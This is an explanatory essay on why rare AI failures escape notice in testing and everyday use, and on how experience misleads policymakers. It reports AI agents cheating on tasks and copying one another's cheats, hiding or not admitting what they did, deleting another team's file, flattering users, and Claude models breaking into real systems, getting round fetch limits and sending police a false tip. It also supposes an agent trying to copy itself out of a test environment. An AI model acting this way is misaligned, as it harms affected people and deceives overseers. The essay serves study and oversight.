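Suppose a system fails seriously once in 10,000 uses, and every use carries the same risk. If p is the failure rate, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 uses, that is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. But if people use the system 100 million times a day, it fails about 10,000 times a day.

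The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates. The fourth column assumes 1,250 uses a year, or five each working day.

| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 uses | Uses for an even chance of meeting one | Time that takes | Failures a day in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | 69 | 3 weeks | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 693 | 7 months | 100,000 |
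| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 6,931 | 5.5 years | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | About 69,300 | 55 years | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | About 693,000 | 550 years | 100 |

Doctors have the same problem with rare side effects. In Hertwig and Wulff's example, a doctor must give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing one seizure, at a rate of 2 in 10,000. For a 99% chance, she would have to give 23,024, which would take about 22 years at 20 a week. She would also have to hear about the seizure, which usually happens at home a week or more after the injection.

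A clean record is still useful evidence, as it was for the clerk whose agent had sent 1,500 emails correctly. Someone with 1,000 uses and no failures can safely rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But 90% of users would have the same record if the rate were 1 in 10,000, and 99.9% would if it were 1 in a million. The record therefore barely helps a user tell those two rates apart, even a user who doesn't underweight rare events as people did in the gambling experiments.

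### The rule of three

A tester who has run a system 300 times without a failure can't report a failure rate of zero. She can report the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with her result, and statisticians have a shortcut for finding it:

1. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n.
2. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
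3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 300 clean runs put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test.) For the user with 1,000 clean uses, the bound is 0.3%, or 30 times the rate of 1 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a single failure in that many runs would raise it by more than half.

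Hertwig and Wulff apply a related formula, Laplace's rule of succession, to people who live near Mount Vesuvius. If something has not happened in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next one at 1/(n + 2). Counting each day as a trial, a resident who has seen 20 quiet years can be more than 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be quiet. The formula is sound, but it assumes that past days are a fair sample of future ones. The resident's 20 years may not be, because Vesuvius last erupted in 1944.

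### Why AI tests break its assumptions

The runs in an AI test are rarely a fair sample of later use either, because testers choose the tasks and users bring others that nobody thought to test. Failures may also be concentrated in a few conditions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. This happened in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these incidents and a fourth found later all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The overall rate of 1 in 23,500 is therefore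 too low for tests with that error and is little help in estimating the rate for tests without it.

Runs may also fail to be independent. Suppose a tester gives an agent 25 tasks, repeats each one five times, and sees no failures. For 125 independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate. But if the agent tends to do the same thing each time it gets the same task, the repeats add almost no information, so she effectively has 25 observations and a bound of about 12%.

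Agents that work together can copy one another's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Telling agents that a cheat had been rejected didn't reliably stop them from copying it. Someone who tested agents one at a time would find little cheating and could badly underestimate how much a team would cheat.

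The rule also holds only if the tester notices every failure. NIST, the US standards institute, used software to search old test logs for cheating and had people confirm each case it found, but warns that the software may have missed others. If a tester detects only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(d × n). With 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3% if she catches every failure, 0.6% if she catches half and 3% if she catches a tenth.

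### Watching 20 runs

Some failures are too rare to show up in a quick trial but common enough to measure with a careful test. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

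Suppose a manager watches each of these agents do 20 tasks before choosing one. If every run carries the average risk, she has the following chances of seeing no cheating at all:

| Agent | Cheating rate | Chance of seeing none in 20 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 85% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 19% | 36 |

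A tester's impressions are good enough to rule out the worst agents, but not to choose between the best. Of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, one cheats about five times as often as the other, yet there is a 37% chance that she sees neither cheat and concludes that they are equally honest. She would easily notice cheating by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

Her chances of seeing the agent cheat also depend on how the cheating is spread across the scenarios. An agent could reach a rate of about 4% by cheating every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. If she watched 20 different scenarios, she would have only a 20% chance of missing the bad one. If she watched a single scenario 20 times, she would have a 96% chance of seeing no cheating.

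Gray Swan's own figures are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, but Faisal gives its margin of error as 1.2% to 7.8%, even though Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times. The tasks were also designed to give agents a chance to cheat, so the rates may be higher than in everyday work.

A published rate can also mislead people who don't check what it is a share of. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of all runs, or 37% of passes. The 37% matters more to a buyer who has seen only the successes. Kouremetis contrasts it with NIST's earlier finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same set of tasks, but NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failed attempts.

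### Failures that more use does not reveal

In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Most users would miss this failure even if it happened every day, because they would see only that they had more space.

More use helps people find rare failures. A company can combine the records of 1,000 employees and find failures that no single employee would expect to encounter. But if nobody recognizes the failures when they happen, the combined records only make everyone more confident in the system.

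Flattery may be a common failure, but it is hard to notice. A man shows a chatbot his business plan, and the chatbot calls it excellent. If the chatbot gives undeserved praise in one conversation out of ten, he may have received it a hundred times after 1,000 conversations without noticing, because it feels like a correct judgment of a good plan. He could check by presenting the plan as a rival's and asking for its weaknesses, but he has no particular reason to try.

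Delayed harm is hard to notice for a different reason. Hertwig and Wulff describe how nearly all young smokers have the same reassuring experience, because the risk of dying of lung cancer rises steeply only decades later. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays might get good marks for three years, then discover in her first job that she can't write a report. By then she has hundreds of pleasant and accurate memories of using the chatbot.

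An agent may also hide what it did. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do, and warns that such behavior can mislead users when they can't easily check whether a task has succeeded. Asking the agent is a poor check, since The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most models wouldn't admit to it afterwards. METR found that in five of the 44 agent incidents in its catalogue, the agent had taken steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But in none of the 44 did an agent succeed in erasing its logs or disabling a monitor, so routine monitoring could have caught them all, including those five.

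People's complaints give some idea of what they notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from websites popular with programmers. Agents doing more than users had asked accounts for 43% of the reports, destructive actions for 17%, and flattery and excessive agreement for 9%. These percentages don't measure how common each failure is. Nobody has verified the reports, and programmers may meet less flattery than people who ask for personal advice. Still, we would expect a low figure for flattery if people mainly report failures that interrupt their work.

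### The Carnegie Mellon survey

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested what people know about failures they may not have encountered. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, they wrote 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, based on incidents in the news. In one, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Each scenario illustrated one of 12 ways generative AI goes wrong, and eight experts checked the match. The researchers randomly assigned 960 people in the United States to scenarios.

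Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that come from design and release decisions, such as a developer collecting data in harmful ways. The researchers conclude that people can be good at using AI while knowing little about the harm companies can cause when developing it.

We would expect this if people learn about failures mainly from use, since talking to a chatbot doesn't reveal where its training data came from. But nearly all the participants were users, so we can't tell from the survey whether use produced the pattern. News coverage could also have produced it, because a chatbot's absurd answer is easier to report than a data contract. The researchers also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended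 to recognize its benefits. That fits the idea that people learn different things from use and from descriptions, although people who study a technology closely may have been more worried about it from the start.

### The update that felt slightly off

Professional testers know more than most users about design decisions and deliberately look for problems, so their impressions may deserve more trust. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 is the best-known case of a company overruling its testers.

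That month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, it explained that the automated tests had looked good before the release and that the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

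The testers had noticed something that no metric covered, because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Such impressions are worth taking seriously because a person who spends hours with a model may notice a change that she wasn't looking for and that nobody had thought to measure. Epoch's staff similarly learned about their models' weaknesses by grading work by hand.

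Yet none of the testers had explicitly reported flattery, though some were worried about the model's tone and style. A manager who hears that a model "feels off" doesn't know what to fix or how serious the problem is. We also don't know how many earlier updates had felt off to somebody and turned out to be harmless. If there were many, it was reasonable to ignore this complaint, even though the decision turned out badly.

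The favorable numbers partly reflected the impressions of users who had tried the model and enjoyed it, so the case is also less of a contest between impressions and numbers than it seems. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the flattery. Both groups had hands-on experience, but the testers were looking for faults and could compare the model with earlier versions, while most users were just using it for everyday tasks. OpenAI has since said that it will let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. It could measure how reliable those concerns are by recording each one before a release and checking later which were right.

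### A false tip to the police

People's impressions of the model didn't help in a 2026 case in Philadelphia. On July 18, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the city's police, and the model used it to submit a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic didn't tell the police until 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

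Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites and systems. Claude submitted sensitive forms, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

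Anthropic's staff probably have as much hands-on experience with Claude as anyone, yet they didn't learn of the tip for more than two months. This is a strong reason not to rely on a general sense that a model behaves well. A person can work with a model every day without knowing what another copy of it is doing in an automated test.

But we can learn little from the case about how good people's judgment is when they do watch. Anyone who had seen the model fill in a form about a homicide would probably have stopped it. The problem was that agents do far more than people can read, so the remedy is to cover more of what agents do with automated monitoring and alerts, not necessarily to improve people's judgment.

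Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that Anthropic also thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test tasks had stated what Claude was allowed to do. But Anthropic points out that users give agents vague tasks every day. A test with clear instructions might therefore miss the failures that vague ones cause.

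### Estimating what testing has not seen

Searching the logs is the most direct way to find failures that nobody noticed. After its first search of the hacking tests missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

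Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of doing so. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like. Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts by hand would not rule out missed incidents either. If people read 3,000 and found none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the incident rate at 0.1%, which would still allow more than 400,000 incidents among the 472 million unflagged transcripts.

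Testers can estimate how many failures they have missed by having two reviewers read the same logs separately. Suppose one finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the failures on the first one's list. If she also found a third of all the failures, the total is about 60. Together they have found 40, so there are about 20 that neither has found. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same subtle failures, which is likely if both are copies of one AI model.

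Testers can also plant opportunities to fail where they are sure to see the result. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built cheats into a standard set of programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on a reviewer to recognize cheating, but it counts only the planted cheats.

Testers can use a method devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate the chance of failures that nobody has thought of. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If a tester has recorded 200 failures and 12 kinds have occurred only once, about 6% of future failures should be of kinds she has never seen. The estimate doesn't measure how harmful those failures will be, and it holds only while people use the system in the same way.

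Testers who know what triggers a failure can produce the trigger deliberately. If an agent loses track of an instruction in one task out of 1,000 and does damage in one out of 50 of those cases, it does damage once in 50,000 tasks. A tester running ordinary tasks would need about 150,000 runs without damage to show that the rate is no higher. If she makes the agent lose an instruction every time, she needs only 150 runs without damage to show that it does damage in at most one such case out of 50. She then multiplies that limit by how often the agent loses instructions in real use, which she has to learn from logs. Summer Yue's weeks with a test inbox apparently never produced the trigger, so a longer trial of the same kind might not have helped her.

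Testers can sometimes predict rare failures even when no test run has failed. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so a tester can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer before it ever does. Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), found that the highest such probability in a set of questions grows predictably as the set gets larger. For example, the riskiest of 100 questions might have a one in a million chance of producing the harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 a one in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million questions would have a one in ten chance. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts assume that later questions resemble the tested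 ones, so they may not hold when someone deliberately looks for different questions to make the model misbehave.

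## How experience misleads policymakers

A minister deciding whether AI companies must test for rare failures will probably never read a test log, but she may well use a chatbot and form an impression of AI before any adviser briefs her. Her use differs from what much of the public experiences, and it seldom exposes her to the risks she has to regulate.

### What officials learn from their own use

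Few public records show what officials do with chatbots. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes a search for such records in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In Britain, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. They included which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government refused later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used one in his role as minister.

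Most civil servants use chatbots far less than Wildberger does. In the summer of 2025, Redbox, a chatbot built for British officials, had over 6,000 users who sent about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly five each. At that rate, an official would need about 27 years to have a 50% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages. Wildberger would reach those odds much sooner, if the failure could happen in his conversations. But no amount of outlining speeches with a chatbot would show him how an agent behaves when it has access to a hospital's records.

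Officials also experience AI mainly as users, while citizens experience it as claimants, patients and job applicants too. Officials may therefore misjudge how those citizens see AI, just as non-claimants misjudged claimants' views in the welfare study by Dong and colleagues.

Officials who see only one answer from a language model can miss some of its failures. AlgorithmWatch sent models the sort of requests officials might write and varied the details. In some cases, changing the politician who would read the answer reversed a model's assessment of the evidence, even though the request asked for an evidence-based answer. An official who sent only one version would get a reasonable-looking assessment and would not see the reversal. Marsh presents these as small-scale tests that can't show how often such reversals occur.

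The closest evidence on how experience might mislead officials comes from spaceflight, hurricanes and floods. Marsh did not measure whether using chatbots changes how risky officials think AI is, and the trials of AI use described earlier recruited members of the public rather than officials.

### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The participants included students, NASA employees and NASA contractors. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure.

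In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the risk feel lower without necessarily lowering the probability people gave for a failure. The players who overestimated the chance of a rare loss but gambled anyway showed a similar gap between estimate and choice. If officials behave this way, a ministry's risk register could list the same probability year after year while the ministry took greater risks, and an auditor who read only the register would miss the change.

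Experience may mislead experts too. Newswise describes research in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods or hurricanes after experiencing a near miss.

A near miss can convince people that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant, according to an article on PreventionWeb. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, one resident may conclude that the city nearly flooded, and another that forecasters exaggerate. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) also treats near misses as events that can make people's decisions more or less risky.

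Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police ended up marked as spam. An official could conclude from this that existing safeguards work, but she could also ask what would have happened if the model had written a more convincing tip.

A near miss is evidence that AI agents will attempt something harmful, and weaker evidence that they will usually fail. Suppose an agent tries five times to copy itself out of a test environment, and a mistyped address stops it each time. An official who had thought that agents never attempt this should now think it much more likely that they will. The five failures are also some evidence that attempts don't usually succeed. If each attempt had an even chance of success, five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time. But if each had a one in four chance, five failures would happen 24% of the time, so she can't rule that out. At those odds, an agent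 that kept trying would need only four attempts on average to succeed. If the official records only that no harm was done, she overlooks the stronger evidence, which is that the agent tried to copy itself at all.

### How broken rules come to seem normal

Organizations that survive many near misses may change their idea of what is safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which departures from a safety rule come to seem acceptable because nothing has gone wrong. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986 because rubber seals in its booster rockets failed.

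The seals were not supposed to erode, but they had on earlier flights. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why this didn't alarm NASA's engineers enough to stop the flights. Sometimes the damage was less on the next flight, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage was so unusual that they thought it unlikely to recur, and other damage recurred so often that it came to seem normal. Following NASA's rules also convinced them that they had done everything possible. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting that foam broke off during launch.

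The people responsible for oversight had little chance of correcting this, because they knew about both problems but relied on the project teams to tell them how serious each one was. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because it can occur without anyone hiding anything. A regulator who knows a new AI model only through its developer's safety report is in much the same position.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, describes how NASA loosened its safety standards. Hot gas had eroded one seal by a third of its radius. In tests, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all. For the engines, NASA first aimed to follow aviation practice, which counts a cracked turbine blade as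 a failure. It later counted only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. The first 24 launches, all without a loss, were only weak evidence for the managers' figure, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe launches. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. The chance of at least one loss in 25 launches was 22% on the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers'.

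Direct experience didn't mislead everyone at NASA equally. The people who worked most closely with the hardware estimated a higher risk of failure. Experience seems to reassure people who see only the safe landings and not the cracked blades. Politicians who use finished AI products mostly see them work.

Two recent works apply the idea to AI. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on agents and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Rehberger argues that companies let agents act on untrusted text, find that it usually goes well, and then reduce or drop human oversight because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

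Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, extend the argument to the companies that build the most advanced models. They contend that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even if it is more capable. They also compare AI companies, which largely design and run their own safety tests, with Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes, when its employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was responsible for.

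Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy from three thoroughly investigated disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Organizations that relaxed a rule and never had an accident don't get a public inquiry. Some of them may have been right, because experience can also show that a rule is too strict. For example, Anthropic departed from an earlier safeguard when it switched from approval prompts to automated checks, but testers had caught few dangerous commands with the prompts. An outsider trying to tell learning from drift could ask whether the organization had measured what the old rule achieved or had only noticed that nothing bad happened when people ignored it.

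Governments can contribute to this drift without working on the technology themselves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that the White House and Congress had to recognize the role of their decisions in the accident. Vaughan describes how political and budget decisions pushed NASA to care more about schedules and costs. A government that urges its AI companies to beat foreign rivals could have a similar effect.

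### Relief after disasters and neglect before them

Officials have a stronger incentive to respond to a disaster than to prevent the next one. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with presidential election results across 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but on average they didn't respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in all.

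One possible reason is that people can't observe the damage that preparedness prevents. A family whose home stays dry behind a new flood wall doesn't know whether the house would have flooded without it. But Healy and Malhotra list other reasons, some of which don't involve misjudging risk. Relief is mostly paid directly to people, who may prefer the money to a share in a flood wall. The wall may also not prevent a flood until after the president who paid for it has left office.

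Politicians may also underestimate voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, says voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators typically think. This doesn't necessarily contradict the election results, since a voter can sincerely support flood walls and still be influenced by relief payments when she votes.

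Flood insurance purchases show how long a disaster affects people's behavior. According to an official estimate cited in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) followed US communities over 18 years and found that the number of policies per person rose by up to 9% after a flood, then declined until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so residents could learn little about their risk from one more flood, and a flood didn't raise the price of a policy.

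Gallagher's data also allow a rare comparison between living through a disaster and hearing about it. Communities that escaped a flood but shared a local television market with flooded ones also bought extra insurance, at about a third of the flooded communities' rate. They reacted just as much when the flooded community had a different flood history from their own, which made its flood weaker evidence about their own risk. Living through a flood had a larger effect than news of it, although the flooded communities had also seen more relevant evidence.

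The effect may fade because people forget and because they move away. Insurance returned to its old level faster in growing communities, where more residents had arrived since the flood. Governments change members too, and a minister who tightens AI rules after a serious incident may have a successor who has only read about the incident. If the rules have an expiry date, they will come up for renewal after several quiet years, when the case for them feels weakest.

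South Korea's experience suggests that governments can also learn from a disaster how to prevent the next one. Hertwig and Wulff note that many observers attribute the country's quick response to COVID-19 to its mishandling of a MERS outbreak in 2015. That outbreak hurt people and embarrassed the authorities. By contrast, the 147 missile tests North Korea carried out between 1984 and March 2020 had become part of ordinary life and left most South Koreans unperturbed. But the lessons of MERS were useful because COVID-19 is a similar disease, also caused by a coronavirus. Officials might learn much about the cause of the first serious AI disaster without learning much about other kinds of failure.

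### What a demonstration can and cannot show

Avoiding AI wouldn't necessarily help officials judge it better. Someone who has never used it, or who gave it up after one bad answer, as in the hot-stove effect, may believe it can't do things it now does every day. Watching it work can quickly correct that belief. According to Marsh, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying an AI tool on a pension bill and being astonished at what it offered, down to specific wording. A written briefing that called the tool "capable of legislative drafting" might have impressed him less.

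A single success can prove that something is possible. A legislator who thinks no AI could break into a bank's computers is proved wrong if she watches a model break into a realistic copy of them. But she still doesn't know how often the model succeeds, because the team may have tried 200 times and shown her the one attempt that worked. Reassuring demonstrations have the same weakness. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a company that tries one in front of her has a 99% chance of showing her a refusal, and she learns nothing about the other 1%.

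A vivid demonstration can also make an unlikely harm look typical. Hertwig and Wulff describe a mere-presentation effect, in which presenting an event to people increases its influence on them. In one study, people thought events such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested were more likely after they had imagined them. The study didn't test demonstrations, but watching a model design a weapon would presumably affect a legislator at least as much. She might then spend most of a testing budget on that danger and leave little for fraud, which is far more common but harder to demonstrate.

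A policymaker can get more out of a demonstration by asking how many attempts the team made, who chose the task and how much help the model had. She could also choose the next task herself to see whether the model can handle something its makers hadn't rehearsed, though one more attempt wouldn't be enough to estimate how often it fails.

### A decision about a danger that has never occurred

Suppose an official must decide whether to make a company test a new model for six weeks before releasing it. The main worry is that the model could help someone sabotage a city's water supply, which nobody has yet done with AI. Suppose also that the delay would cost $100 million, an attack would do $50 billion of damage, and the tests would prevent half of such attacks. Whether the tests are worth the cost then depends on how likely an attack is without them.

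| Chance of an attack if the company skips the tests | Expected damage the tests prevent | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $250 million | Yes |
| 1 in 250 | $100 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $250,000 | No |

The company has released 12 earlier models without an attack. This would happen 89% of the time if each model carried a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, and almost always if the chance were 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, 12 releases are too few to exclude even a chance of one in five. The official therefore can't tell from the record which row of the table applies, and the record would help her even less if the new model were much more capable than the old ones.

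A policymaker who knows AI only from using it has perhaps a year of summaries and draft letters to go on. None of them had anything to do with water supplies, so she has no relevant observations. She will probably feel that she has hundreds, and reject the tests as a waste of $100 million. But she has learned enough from using these models to know that a lobbyist is wrong if he says they can't follow a complicated technical document.

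A policymaker who has only read reports at least knows what the danger is. But the reports' risk estimates may differ as widely as those of NASA's engineers and managers did, and a frightening scenario may lead her to choose as if the highest estimate were correct. She may also misread the technical results. If she reads that the model gave useful answers to 4 out of 10 questions about water treatment, she can't easily judge whether that is alarming or no more help than a textbook would give.

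An official who has both used a model and read reports on its risks has an advantage only if she uses each source for the judgments it can support. Her own use can help her judge whether claims about the model's general abilities are plausible. She has to rely on the reports to judge the chance of an attack, and ask why their estimates differ. Over a year of pleasant use, her experience may gradually override a report she read in January. To guard against this, she could reread the report before deciding, or ask the testers to show her their failed attempts as well as their successes.

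She should also consider what the tests would reveal. The table uses a fixed chance of an attack, but six weeks of testing might show that the model gives a saboteur no real help, or a great deal. If she refuses to require tests because there is no evidence of danger, she gives up one of the few ways to get that evidence before an attack.

If the policymaker requires the tests and nothing goes wrong after the release, the $100 million cost will be obvious, but nobody will know whether the tests prevented anything. After three or four such releases, the company will probably ask for shorter tests and point to its clean record. That request might be reasonable, and she will find it easier to judge if she wrote down, before the first release, which test results would justify shortening them.

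## Conveying rare risks through simulated experience

A policymaker can't wait for an AI disaster to learn how likely one is, and her everyday use of chatbots gives her no evidence about it. Simulated experience is a possible substitute. People sample outcomes from a model of the risk instead of reading its probabilities. They might press a button that draws one outcome at a time, as in the gambling experiments, or watch what happens to 100 imaginary people at once.

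### Drawing outcomes instead of reading odds

People find probabilities hard to reason about, but they are good at noticing how often things happen. In *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer used this ability to help people with seven well-known probability problems. Participants answered the problems both with and without watching a simulation produce outcomes one by one. In a second experiment, participants interpreted a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. After watching simulated outcomes, even people who knew little about statistics answered accurately, and many preferred to learn this way.

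In the published version, *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), Hogarth and Soyer compare "kind" experience, which reflects the true odds, with descriptions that people find hard to understand, so their results don't show that simulation works better than a clear description. But in *Using simulated experience to make sense of big data* (2015), they conclude from their research, which included a test of 257 economics scholars, that experts can misread descriptions too. In *Communicating forecasts* (2015), they recommend that forecasters give decision makers a model to sample from.

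Simulation can also lead people to take more risk. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) had participants divide money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Participants first learned about the funds by reading numbers, sampling possible returns, seeing graphs, or using a "risk tool" that combined all three. Those who sampled returns, with or without the rest of the tool, put more money into the risky fund. They may have learned that losses were less likely than they had feared, or underweighted the losses, as people often do after sampling. Learning is the more likely explanation for those who used the risk tool, because they also remembered the fund's average return and chance of loss more accurately.

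### Natural frequencies and fact boxes

A fair test of simulation would compare it with the clearest descriptions available. One such format is natural frequencies, which replace percentages with counts of cases from a single group. Suppose an AI agent cheats in 0.1% of its runs, and a monitor flags 90% of the runs with cheating and 5% of the honest ones. Most people would struggle to work out how likely a flagged run is to involve cheating. In natural frequencies, the same facts are easier to follow:

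- Of 10,000 runs, 10 involve cheating, and the monitor flags 9 of them.
- The other 9,990 runs are honest, and the monitor flags about 500 of them.
- So only 9 of about 509 flagged runs, or fewer than 2%, involve cheating.

A fact box is a short table of the benefits and harms of a treatment, based on the best evidence available. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of one that compares outcomes for children with middle-ear infections who took antibiotics and those who took sugar pills. A company could make a fact box for an AI agent, showing how many of 10,000 tasks went wrong with the agent and how many went wrong when employees did the work themselves.

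Trials with four groups of people compared fact boxes with simulations about strong opioids. Many patients in Germany take these drugs for long-lasting pain unrelated to cancer, although there is little evidence that the drugs help them in the long run. Both formats showed what happens to 100 patients who take strong opioids and to 100 who take another painkiller or a placebo. People with the fact box moved the mouse over its cells to reveal the numbers, while people with the simulation pressed "play" and watched the benefits and harms develop over 12 months.

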